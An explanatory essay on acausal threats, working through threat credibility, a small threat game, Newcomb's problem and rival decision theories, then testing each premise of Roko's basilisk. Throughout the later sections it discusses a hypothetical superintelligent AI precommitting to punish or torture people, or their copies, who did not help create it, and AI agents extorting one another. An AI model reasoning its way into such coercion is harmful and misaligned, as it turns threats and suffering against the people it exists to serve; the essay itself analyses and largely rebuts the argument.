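# Acausal threat arguments and their influence on AI developers

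## Threats, commitments and decisions that depend on prediction

An acausal threat is a threat between parties who never make contact. The target predicts that a distant or future agent, which may not yet exist, would punish a certain choice, and so avoids that choice. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. Its best-known example is Roko's basilisk, an argument from 2010 in which a future artificial intelligence punishes people who foresaw it and did not help to create it. The argument first appeared on a website where people discussed the risks of advanced AI, so whether it influenced what people did is worth examining separately from whether it is sound.

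Most of the logic of acausal threats comes from the study of ordinary threats, which economists and military strategists took up in the 1950s. Unlike an ordinary threat, an acausal threat is made without a message. Knowing what an ordinary threat needs to work helps explain what has to replace that message.

### Threats, offers and warnings

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off unless they meet a demand, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline for comparison. In a street robbery the baseline is clear, since the victim would otherwise have kept their money, but in other cases it is harder to identify. Vladimir Nesov discusses this problem in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a post on LessWrong, an online community that discusses reasoning, decision theory and AI. On Nesov's account, a blackmailer leaves you with two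 options that are both worse than the default, one of which suits the blackmailer. If the default had been worse than both options, the same choice would count as ordinary bargaining. But once someone has made the demand, the default is no longer available, and the remaining payoffs look alike in the two cases. *Factors of extortion scenarios* similarly observes that when a target gives in to avoid a punishment, both sides end up better off than if the punishment had gone ahead, which resembles gains from trade.

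Many people would like to refuse threats and accept trades, but how clear that policy is depends on the baseline used to tell them apart. A commenter under Nesov's post proposed using whatever the other party would do if they did not think of you as someone who responds to incentives. Suppose a bystander asks for $1,000 before pulling a drowning child out of a pond. The request is blackmail if the bystander would have rescued the child anyway, and a trade if they would have walked on. The commenter noted that under this baseline, other people would gain by turning themselves into creatures who enjoy doing harm, because their threats would then count as trades. A reply in the same thread objected that an agent incapable of responding to incentives is not well defined.

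The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) made a different distinction, between threats and warnings, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In his sense, people make a threat when they declare that they will do something they would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion arose, such as shooting a trespasser. Telling the trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, because you would want to call them anyway. A warning conveys incentives the speaker already has, whereas someone who makes a threat has incentives not to carry it out and has to change or overcome them.

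### Why threats need credibility

The only purpose of a threat is to change the target's choice. If the target refuses anyway, punishing them takes money or effort, or leads to injury, and gains the threatener nothing. As Schelling put it, the threatener has no incentive to carry out the threat either before the event or after it. But a threatener who expects the threat to succeed does have an incentive to bind themselves beforehand, since a successful threat never has to be carried out. Making punishment more certain makes the target less likely to refuse, so the punishment is less likely to happen. A threat is credible when the target has good reason to believe that the threatener would carry it out even at a loss, and a target who sees that the threatener can still back down has no such reason.

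The usual remedy is precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act that one might not choose when the time comes. In a 1959 lecture published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the strategic analyst Daniel Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat plausible. Threateners can bind themselves irrevocably, stake something that they lose if they back down, leave the victim unsure what a rational person would do, or appear irrational, which Ellsberg said Hitler did by being irrational. In one of Schelling's examples, a driver speeds up until it is too late to brake, so the other driver has to avoid the crash. In another, a threatener hands the decision to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the punishment and who suffers none of its other consequences.

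Reputation also helps make threats credible, though less than one might expect. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* explains that someone who has kept four promises has given evidence that they will keep a fifth, but four successful threats are no evidence that someone would carry out a fifth, because a successful threat never has to be carried out. To build a record, the threatener must sometimes fail and then carry out the punishment at a loss to themselves.

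Schelling argued, against the common view, that a threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. A driver who threatens to smash his new car into someone's old one may well get his way if the other driver believes him. A threat often needs to come with a promise, because a target who expects to suffer even after complying has no reason to comply. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, gives the example of ransomware hackers, who will collect more ransoms if they can credibly commit to restoring the data. More generally, the ability to make binding commitments would help AI agents trust one another, but it would also help them extort others.

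### The threat game

A small game between a sender and a target shows how these ideas interact. The sender either threatens the target or does nothing, and a sender who threatens must punish the target if it refuses. The target's policy is either to pay when threatened or to refuse. Each cell below lists the sender's payoff first and the target's second.

| | Target's policy is to pay | Target's policy is to refuse |
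|---|---|---|
| **Sender threatens** | 3, −3 | −1, −10 |
| **Sender does nothing** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Payment moves three units from the target to the sender. Punishment costs the target ten and the sender one.

That single unit is why the threat would not be credible without a commitment. Suppose the sender could still back down after a refusal without losing anything. Backing down would bring 0 and punishing would bring −1, so the sender would back down, and a target who knew this would refuse. Schelling suggested thinking of a commitment as a penalty that people attach to their own retreat. Here any penalty above one unit is enough. A penalty of half a unit is too small, because the sender would rather lose half a unit than a whole one. The threat game assumes that a sufficient penalty is in place from the moment the sender threatens.

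To predict what the players will do, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) defines this as a prediction of a strategy for each player such that everyone's strategy is the best they can do given what the others are predicted to do. The threat game has two Nash equilibria.

In the extortion equilibrium, the sender threatens and the target's policy is to pay. The sender's payoff would fall from 3 to 0 if it did nothing, and the target's would fall from −3 to −10 if it refused, so neither gains by changing. In the no-threat equilibrium, the sender does nothing and the target's policy is to refuse. The sender's payoff would fall from 0 to −1 if it threatened, and the target gets 0 under either policy when no threat comes.

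Letting the players randomise adds no new outcome. If the target pays with probability *p*, the sender's expected payoff from a threat is 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, which is positive only when *p* exceeds one quarter. A sender therefore gains nothing by threatening someone who refuses at least three times in four.

Which equilibrium the players reach depends on the payoffs and on who commits first. If the sender commits to carrying out the threat and the target learns of it, the target must choose between −3 for paying and −10 for refusing, so it pays. If the target commits to refusing and the sender learns of it in time, the sender must choose between −1 for carrying out the threat and 0 for doing nothing, so it does nothing. Schelling imagined a society in which everybody treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, and concluded that the first person to make a firm offer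 there wins the bargain. He then considered bargaining by letter, where each party may sign a binding letter before the other's arrives, leaving both stuck with incompatible commitments. In the threat game, this gives the sender −1 and the target −10, the worst result for each.

Timing also limits the target's other defences. People who seem too obstinate to heed a threat, or who cannot receive messages, may never get one. Schelling remarked that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home. These defences must be in place before the threatener makes the commitment, because being unreachable does not help once the threatener has sent a threat that nobody can withdraw.

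If the sender threatens, paying brings the target −3 and refusing brings −10. If the sender does nothing, both policies bring 0. Whichever the sender does, refusing is never better than paying, and it is worse if there is a threat, so game theorists would call it a weakly dominated policy. A target who regards the sender's move as settled therefore has no reason to adopt it. The case for refusing depends entirely on the sender foreseeing the refusal and holding back because of it.

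### When prediction replaces observation

So far, the sender has seen the target commit to a policy. Suppose instead that the sender can only predict the policy, and that its predictions are right with probability *a*. It threatens the targets it expects to pay and leaves the others alone. A target with a policy of paying is threatened with probability *a*, so its expected payoff is −3*a*. A target with a policy of refusing is threatened only when the sender predicts wrongly, so its expected payoff is −10(1 − *a*). Refusing is the better policy when *a* exceeds 10/13, or about 77 per cent, so even imperfect prediction can make refusing worthwhile without a visible commitment.

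The dominance argument remains, however, because the sender has already made the prediction by the time the target acts, and nothing the target does can change it. Philosophers disagree about whether the target should reason from the fixed past or from the link between its choice and the prediction. They have argued about this since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle that he credited to the physicist William Newcomb.

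In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already filled the opaque box if she expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor has been right 99 per cent of the time.

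Two opposing arguments each seem compelling by themselves. One is that the contents of the opaque box are already fixed, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. The other is that people who take only the opaque box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while people who take both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus $1,000, or $11,000.

The puzzle arises even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss, as the philosopher David Lewis showed in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). The two lines of reasoning conflict as soon as the agent puts the predictor's average reliability above (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, this threshold is 0.5005. The prediction can come before, during or after the choice, provided that the choice cannot affect it. It can consist of simply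 running a replica of the agent and seeing what the replica does. Lewis allowed for replicas made of flesh, marks on paper or bits in a computer.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein likewise stressed that partial prediction is enough to create such cases. They can arise wherever others know something about how an agent decides and act on what they expect it to do. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli expected AI systems to face these cases far more often than people do, because other agents can copy or inspect a system's code.

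Lewis's title refers to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between private and joint interest. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other does. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting therefore brings a player $1,000 more whatever the other does. Lewis pointed out that each player faces Newcomb's problem, with the other player as the predictor. Each gets the million if and only if the other cooperates, and the other's choice is some guide to their own because both are people in the same predicament.

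The resemblance is closest in the copy prisoner's dilemma, in which the other player is an exact copy of oneself. The copies sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but they know that they reason identically, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) thought this gives each copy a kind of control over the other, which he called "quasi-causing". In his example, the universe has two matching halves, with a double of you in the other one, and you can get a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. Leslie granted that this is not true causation but held that it guarantees results just as well. Lewis had supplied much of the reasoning, but he thought it rational to take the thousand however reliable the predictor is, and to defect however alike the prisoners are.

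### What the main decision theories recommend

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that one should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. Its followers take both boxes and defect against their copies. Let *q* be the probability that the opaque box is full. Since the choice cannot change *q*, one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that a good decision is efficacious rather than just auspicious, meaning that it produces a good outcome and doesn't merely provide evidence of one. The most common objection is that one-boxers end up rich. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that such rewards don't make a choice rational. They can still favor committing in advance. If they could bind themselves to one-boxing before the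 predictor makes her prediction, they would, because a commitment made at that point causes the box to be full.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) says that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Its followers compare the $990,000 with the $11,000 and take one box. They also cooperate with their copies, because cooperating is strong evidence that the copies are cooperating too. The usual counterexample is an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. In its simplest form, EDT leads people in that world to give up smoking because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion, even though giving up does nothing to prevent cancer. Defenders have developed versions of the theory that avoid this result, though Yudkowsky and Soares noted that the same refinements can lead people to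 take both boxes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the founder of LessWrong, developed timeless decision theory (TDT) to try to win the million in Newcomb's problem without needlessly giving up smoking in the smoking lesion problem. He developed its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI research organisation. FDT says that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compared an agent and her predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, which give the same answer to the same sum even though neither affects the other. A follower of FDT therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem, since an accurate predictor has in effect already run her reasoning, and cooperates with her copy in a prisoner's dilemma.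 She also smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion contains no model of how she decides.

MacDermott and colleagues described FDT as a variant of CDT whose followers choose a decision rule instead of a single act and count the rule's logical consequences as well as its physical ones. These changes do not make FDT's followers cooperate with everyone. According to *Roko's basilisk*, an account of the affair on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, a follower of TDT can rely on the other player in a prisoner's dilemma only if that player also follows TDT and both have common knowledge of this.

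Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the theory that one should follow the policy that looked best before one's present observations. The Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates it to 13 August 2009, when the cryptographer Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong. Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI that has access to its own source code and to a string of data containing all its memories and perceptions, and that must choose an output. In the exact version given by McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the algorithm begins with a calculation in which the data play no part. It goes through every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs and computes

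EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*),

where the sum runs over possible courses of events *E*, M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements *f*, and U(*E*) is the value of *E*. Only after finding the best mapping does the algorithm look at the actual input and return whatever that mapping assigns to it. A follower of UDT takes one box and cooperates with her copy, as a follower of FDT would.

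A variant of Newcomb's problem shows what refusing to update means in practice. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put $1 million in one of them only if she expected the agent, on seeing it, to leave the $1,000 in the other. When the million is there, followers of CDT take both boxes, and so do followers of EDT, because their choice no longer gives them any evidence about the contents. Followers of UDT and FDT still take only the million, because that policy made it likely to be there. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. On his view, a pattern of behaviour can make people rich without being rational, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares count wealth across such problems as evidence for a theory.

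The same disagreement arises in the threat game. A target who has received a threat is like someone looking at transparent boxes: they can already see the sender's move, and refusing would leave them seven units worse off than paying. Whether to refuse anyway depends on how much weight the target gives to the policy that would have looked best beforehand. Giving weight to that policy still does not solve the problem. As *The Game Theory of Blackmail* points out, if both players follow UDT, every game between them becomes a simultaneous choice of complete policies, so neither can claim to have moved first. They again face the original table, in which extortion and no threat are both equilibria.

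### Acausal trade and acausal threats

If agents can cooperate with their copies without communicating, they might also be able to cooperate with agents who merely resemble them or whom they understand well. In acausal trade, agents who cannot communicate benefit each other by each predicting what the other wants and doing it, possibly without any direct evidence that the other exists. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* traces the idea to attempts to explain how players could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once.

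An acausal threat, or acausal blackmail, is a threat whose maker cannot contact or causally affect the target when the target decides how to act, and which works only because the target predicts it. A future agent might reach a person who is still alive, but nothing it does then can change what that person decided years before. An acausal threat needs a predictor, a maker with a motive to follow through, and a target who responds.

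In an acausal threat, the target is the main predictor. Schelling observed that in an ordinary threat, both the threat and the commitment behind it have to be communicated. Here the target must work out without any message that a certain agent exists or will exist, what it wants, and that it would punish a refusal. The Alignment Forum gives the example of an earlier agent who knows the exact source code of a later one. The threatener also needs some understanding of the target, because a policy of punishing refusers is worth adopting only if the target's choice depends on having predicted that policy. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that, as far as he understood the matter, nobody on Earth had the knowledge needed to get themselves blackmailed in this way, even if they were trying to.

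The threatener's motive to follow through raises the credibility problem again, in a more severe form. Once the target has chosen, punishment leaves the threatener worse off and cannot change the past. A threatener who follows CDT compares −1 for punishing with 0 for not punishing, and does not punish. Followers of TDT, FDT or UDT might see the punishment as part of a policy that has already influenced the target, who predicted it, and so might have a reason to carry it out. As Yudkowsky pointed out, though, the threatener does best if the target believes in the punishment and the threatener then does not carry it out. A target who cannot rule that out has little reason to give in. Ordinary extortionists address such doubts by showing the target a contract or a forfeit. An agent that cannot make contact cannot do this, so the target has to rely on what it can deduce about the agent.

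The last requirement is a target whose choice depends on the prediction. If the target would refuse regardless, the threatener is in the right-hand column of the threat game and does one unit better by doing nothing than by threatening. The same holds for a target who has never thought about the threat. A messenger can eventually deliver an ordinary threat to someone who was unreachable, but nobody delivers an acausal threat, so a person who never works through the reasoning cannot receive it.

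## Roko's argument, premise by premise

Roko's basilisk is named after a LessWrong user called Roko, who published the argument on 23 July 2010 in a post titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Another user added "basilisk" in 2011, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because the argument supposedly endangered anyone who read it. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, but long quotations survive, including those in *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, which is often critical of LessWrong.

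### What Roko wrote and why

Roko was writing about people who wanted to give all they could to reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. He suggested that even a good outcome, in which a superintelligent AI came to power and served human values, might go badly for them. The AI, he wrote, might have "precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks but had not given their entire disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would push people to give more, which would make the good outcome more likely.

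In Roko's scenario, the AI would punish people who were already working to reduce existential risk, perhaps the less generous half of them, while those who had ignored the problem would enjoy the good future. Roko thought the AI would especially target people who had considered this possibility, because they had a better chance of mentally simulating its source code. He called the punishment unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall.

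The "trick" in the title was a way for donors to escape the threat. It relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so anyone who buys a lottery ticket will win in some branch. Roko argued that a buyer who had firmly committed to donating the winnings would have kept their side of the bargain for the price of a ticket. A commenter asked whether he was actually doing this, and he answered "sure".

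Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* (2015) explains that Roko was arguing against building a certain kind of AI, though many later retellings present his argument as an appeal for money. Roko claimed that if people built this AI, it would punish those who had not helped. Someone who accepts that claim could conclude that they should help, or that nobody should build the AI. Roko drew the second conclusion. A commenter named Gerard remarked that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks, rather than donations, to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was then known. Roko replied, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted the institute to replace its proposed goal for AI with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". He still wanted people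 to fund work on existential risk, as the lottery scheme shows.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

That goal was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a way to specify what a superintelligent AI should do. Programmers who wrote down what they thought people wanted would probably leave out or misstate something important. As LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes it, the AI would instead predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were "more the people we wished we were". It would repeat this prediction for humanity as a whole and look for desires on which people converge.

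CEV was an informal proposal, and nobody had written a program that could calculate it. Yudkowsky added a note to his document saying it had started to go out of date within two days. In 2010, however, people on LessWrong were still discussing CEV as the plan for a "Friendly AI", their term for a superintelligent AI that reliably preserves human values.

Roko worried that an AI with this goal would have a moral reason to make threats. More than 150,000 people die every day, and a benevolent superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. If threatening a few thousand donors made it arrive even slightly sooner, a utilitarian calculation could favour the threat. However, Roko wrote that CEV might do this "if it were an acausal decision-maker", meaning that the AI would also need a decision theory that gave it a reason to try to influence choices people had already made.

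### Alice and Bob

The Alignment Forum account illustrates the decision theory with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob, but she has read his source code and is certain that he will exist. Bob's program checks whether Alice left him a large sum of money. He does things she likes if she did, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice knows this, so she has a reason to leave the money, even though Bob does not exist yet and has never sent her a message.

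Whether Bob would behave this way depends on how he makes decisions. If he follows CDT, he treats Alice's choice as settled and independent of his own. Rewarding or punishing her would use resources without changing her choice, so he would do neither. Alice would see this in his code and keep her money. If Bob follows TDT or UDT, he can reason that Alice is in effect running a copy of his code in her head when she models him accurately. Her decision then depends on his, much as the decisions of two copies depend on each other in a prisoner's dilemma. A policy of punishing her for refusing might therefore get him the money.

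The example shows that a threat can influence earlier actions without backward causation. But it assumes that Alice has the exact code, knows that Bob will exist, and knows what he wants from her. It also leaves open whether she would give in, since she could have a policy of refusing threats and Bob might know that. To apply the example to people and a future AI, Roko needed a substitute for each of these assumptions.

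### The six premises

Roko did not set his argument out formally, but it needs at least the following premises:

1. A superintelligent AI of the relevant kind will exist.
2. The AI gains if people who foresaw it felt pressure to help create it.
3. Its decision theory leads it to carry out the punishment, although the past is fixed.
4. People can predict the AI well enough for their choices to depend on its actual policy.
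5. The AI can identify the people who foresaw it and did not help, and can punish them.
6. Its values allow it to do so.

If any one of these premises is false, the AI either has no reason to punish anyone or is unable to. Most LessWrong users rejected the argument, though they disagreed about which premise was false.

A later LessWrong post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, treats it as a reason for concern that readers agreed the argument fails but disagreed about why. The post defends a revised version that drops CEV and lets the AI have almost any goal that it can pursue only if it exists. The revision makes some premises easier to defend and others harder.

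### Whether the AI would exist and gain from the threat

In 2010 there was a reasonable case for premise 1. SIAI existed to create a Friendly AI, and CEV was the best-known proposal for the AI's goal. Roko also didn't need to show that the project would succeed, since he was asking what would happen to donors if it did.

The obvious objection is that the builders choose what they build. Yudkowsky said that if he had expected a design to torture people who had not helped, he "would just build a different AI instead". Anyone convinced by Roko's argument would have the same reason to change the design, so the more persuasive the argument is, the less likely its first premise becomes. Defenders can reply that other builders might be less careful, or might not understand their own system well enough to notice the problem. The revised version allows for this by covering a much wider range of AIs.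 But a person who fears an AI with unknown goals and unknown builders does not know whom to help, whereas a donor in 2010 knew which project Roko had in mind.

Premise 2 has a similar difficulty. The AI gains only from people who help because of the threat, not from those who would have helped anyway, and it loses something by punishing those who refuse. With the payoffs in the threat game, an AI that applies the same policy to many people gains only if more than a quarter of them help because of the threat. People who react by opposing the project make the result worse for the AI. Gerard predicted in his remark about pitchforks that many would, and Roko accepted this in his reply. But if the prospect of punishment leads people to refuse to build the AI, a policy of punishment makes the AI less likely to exist, and an AI that understood this would have a reason not to adopt the policy.

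RationalWiki reports a different doubt, raised by the science fiction writer Charles Stross. If people build only a simple "seed" AI that then improves itself many times, they contribute very indirectly to the final system. Stross compared punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee what her descendants would do. This is a good objection to blaming people for the delay. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the AI would gain from threatening them, because even a small, indirect contribution could be valuable if the stakes were high enough. The indirectness also makes it harder to know what counts as helping.

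### Why the AI would follow through

Suppose someone refuses to help in 2010 and an AI punishes them in 2050. For the person, the punishment is an ordinary effect of refusing, just as a fine is an effect of speeding. A follower of CDT who expected the punishment would count it as a reason not to refuse. But the AI cannot affect what the person did forty years earlier, so its motive to punish is the only acausal part of the argument.

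People can therefore be at risk without accepting any unusual decision theory. David Auerbach wrote in a 2014 *Slate* article, quoted in the Alignment Forum account, that the basilisk poses no threat to people who do not subscribe to the theories behind it. But if an AI did follow TDT and had a policy of punishing people, a person could not escape by preferring CDT. They would be safe only if one of the premises about the AI were false, or if they were known to refuse threats, which is not the same as rejecting TDT. If the person has died and the AI can punish only a copy, the punishment matters to the person only if they care what happens to the copy.

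Yudkowsky's first objection, which he called the "most blatant obstacle" in a 2014 Reddit comment, is that a future agent has no incentive to follow through on the threat. This objection is decisive for an AI that follows CDT, because by its reasoning, carrying out the threat would only waste resources.

However, Yudkowsky did not think this objection was enough by itself. He had designed TDT partly to challenge the view that rational agents must always defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and many philosophers had challenged that view in other ways. He pointed out that most of these challenges also apply to the claim that an AI could never have a reason to carry out a threat after the event. If an AI keeps a disadvantageous promise because the other party predicted that it would, it might carry out a disadvantageous threat for a similar reason.

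Premise 3 therefore depends on which decision theory the AI uses, and defenders need a reason to expect a suitable one. They might say that any sufficiently intelligent AI would adopt something like TDT because it leads to better results. The LessWrong user tailcalled objected that this holds only for deals that begin after the AI makes the change. An AI that starts out following CDT has a reason to become an agent that keeps its promises, because others will then treat it better. It has no such reason to honour deals that started before it existed, since changing itself now cannot affect what people did then. Soares and Fallenstein described the same limit in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, where agents that rewrite themselves do well only in Newcomb-like situations that begin in their future.

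Roko's threat begins in the AI's past, so an AI following CDT would have no reason to carry it out. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* replies that an AI can still influence the past acausally, just as a player's reasoning in Newcomb's problem is linked to an earlier prediction. That would matter to an AI that already treated such links as reasons to act, but tailcalled's point was that an AI following CDT would never start doing so. The reply therefore works only if the builders give the AI an acausal decision theory from the start. Roko could reasonably worry about that in 2010, because Yudkowsky was developing TDT with AI in mind. It is much less clear why the wide range of AIs in the revised version would be built that way.

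The same post suggests that the AI could use fewer resources by carrying out the punishment only in rare, randomly selected circumstances. But this also weakens the threat. In the threat game, a target loses three units by giving in and ten if punished. If the sender punishes only one refusal in ten, a target who refuses loses one unit on average, so refusing becomes the better choice. To make the target give in at that rate, the sender would have to raise the punishment above 30 units. And when the rare circumstances did occur, the AI would still gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so it would still need a reason to follow the policy.

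### What people would need to know about the AI

Yudkowsky pointed out that even an AI that could bind itself to punish people would do better if they believed the threat but the AI never carried it out. He compared this to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player hopes to defect while the other cooperates.

The threat game can make this objection more exact. Suppose that people help with probability *s* if the AI would sincerely punish those who refuse, and with probability *b* if it is bluffing. A sincere AI is in the position of the sender in the threat game, so its expected payoff is 4*s* − 1. A bluffing AI never pays for a punishment, so its expected payoff is 3*b*. Sincerity is the better policy only if

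*s* > (1 + 3*b*)/4.

If people cannot tell a sincere AI from a bluffing one, *s* and *b* are equal, and the condition would require a probability greater than 1, so the AI never gains by being sincere, however frightened people are. If half of people would help a bluffing AI, more than five eighths would have to help a sincere one for the AI to gain by being sincere. Its motive to punish comes from the extra help it gets because people can tell that it is sincere.

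Premise 4 therefore requires people's beliefs to track what the real AI would do. Imagining an AI that punishes them is not enough. Alice could meet this requirement because she had Bob's source code. In 2010 nobody had the source code of a superintelligent AI or, in Yudkowsky's view, any adequate substitute for it. He accepted that two AIs with detailed knowledge of each other might overcome this obstacle if both were highly motivated to cooperate. He could not see why a person would make that effort just to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats.

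*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* disputes how much a person needs to know about the AI. It argues that most of what goes on in a superintelligent mind has no bearing on whether it would punish people who refused to help it. Only one short line of reasoning matters, and a person can follow it: if people expect punishment they will help, so an AI benefits from being one that punishes. On this view, a person who understands the argument already understands the relevant part of the AI. Similarly, someone who knows the rules of chess can guess that a strong program would give up a pawn rather than a queen, without being able to predict its moves.

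However, a person also has to know whether anything else in the AI's mind would override that reasoning. The AI might have an easier way to get what it wants, or a reason to avoid a reputation for cruelty, or it might notice that people cannot tell whether it is bluffing. The post excludes these possibilities by defining the basilisk as an AI that adopts the policy despite any countervailing reasons. People could easily predict what such an AI would do, but the definition gives them no evidence that a real AI will fit it.

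The post itself raises a related problem, which is that a superintelligent AI might run through the argument as a person would, in an isolated part of its mind, and then ignore the result. It answers that if the AI can correctly ignore the argument, the person who found it convincing was mistaken. That is true, but it means the person can predict the AI only if the argument is sound, so they cannot use their prediction to show that it is sound. The post also points out that many people remain disturbed by the basilisk, but this doesn't help, because they could be just as disturbed if every future AI were certain to leave them alone.

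Yudkowsky said in 2014 that he knew of other obstacles but would not describe them, in case somebody found a way around the ones he had already explained. Readers cannot assess the objections he withheld. The ones he published show that premise 4 lacks support, but they do not prove that no agent could satisfy it. In his comment he said that "so far as I know" the basilisk does not work.

### Finding and punishing the right people

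Premise 5 is easiest to defend if the AI arrives while the people concerned are still alive. The AI could search the internet for those who discussed the argument and compare what they wrote with what they did. Donations leave records, and LessWrong users had talked about theirs in public. A superintelligent AI with as much power as Roko imagined could presumably reach these people easily.

Private thoughts are a harder case. Many people might have read the argument without commenting on it, and others might have helped without leaving a trace. Sparing people who refused or punishing people who helped would weaken the threat, because a target has a reason to comply only if complying makes punishment much less likely. In the threat game, a target loses ten units if punished and three by complying, so complying is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of punishment by more than 30 percentage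 points. An AI that punished 60 per cent of those who refused and 40 per cent of those who complied would give nobody enough reason to comply.

If the people to be punished have died, the AI would have to reconstruct them and punish the copies. RationalWiki's objection is that an accurate reconstruction would need an enormous amount of information that no longer exists. Some LessWrong users thought that an approximate copy might be enough, but such a copy is also worse evidence of what the original person knew and decided. These practical problems do not apply to people who are still alive when the AI exists.

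### Whether its values would allow it

Premise 6 mattered most to Roko because his complaint was about CEV. He supported the premise with the utilitarian calculation that the lives saved by an earlier arrival outweigh the suffering of a few donors.

Yudkowsky put the probability that a Friendly AI would torture people for not helping it at about zero. Torture and blackmail are contrary to ordinary human values, so an AI that used them would not be Friendly in his sense. CEV is also supposed to follow what people would want on reflection, and few people would want a benevolent AI to torture the less generous half of those who had tried to create it. Roko had in effect assumed that humanity's considered values would be a simple form of utilitarianism.

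This is a strong objection to Roko's original version, but it relies on CEV working as intended. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg describes how one way of calculating it could go wrong. In this version, a kind of parliament settles disagreements about what the AI should do. Suppose that one randomly chosen person gets their way if negotiations fail, and that 1 per cent of people want to torment everybody else. If everybody else regards this as more than 100 times as bad as their own ideal future is good, a 1 per cent chance of torment outweighs a 99 per cent chance of that future. They would accept terrible terms to avoid the lottery, so a small, cruel minority would have great power over the outcome. Cederborg argues that the problem is avoidable, for instance by giving each person meaningful influence over preferences that concern them.

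The example shows that an AI labelled "CEV" might not be safe for everybody. It gives less support to Roko's prediction, because the cruelty in the example comes from people who want it for its own sake, while Roko expected it to come from benevolence.

The revised argument avoids the dispute by dropping the assumption that the AI is benevolent. An AI that does not care about people would have no moral objection to torturing them. But in Roko's version, donors already had a reason to help, because the AI would save an enormous number of lives, and the threat only added to that reason. An AI that does not care about people offers no such reason, so anyone who helped it out of fear would be helping to create something they had every other reason to prevent. The post nonetheless concludes that a person already caught up in the argument would rationally choose to speed up AI development, whereas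 Roko wanted his readers to change the AI's goal.

### If people program the punishment themselves

Most of these difficulties disappear if the AI's builders program it to punish people who knew about the project and did not help. Punishing those people is then one of the AI's goals, so it needs no special decision theory and would punish them even if it followed CDT and gained nothing else. Its values allow the punishment because the builders chose them. Nobody has to deduce its policy, because the builders can announce it and publish the code.

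The result is an ordinary threat. The builders exist at the same time as their targets and can send them messages. They use the AI as one of Schelling's threateners uses an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the punishment. The AI by itself is closer to issuing what Schelling called a warning, since it would want to punish people anyway.

A threat of this kind could also spread by itself. Even if nobody wants the AI to exist, each person may fear that others will build it. Under the values used in the threat game, someone who thinks their own help won't affect whether the AI exists should join the builders if they put the probability that it will exist above 30 per cent. Each person who joins makes success more likely, which gives others a reason to join. If people expect few others to join, however, success is unlikely and nobody has a reason to start. Both outcomes are stable, as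 in a bank run, where customers rush to withdraw their money only because they expect others to do so.

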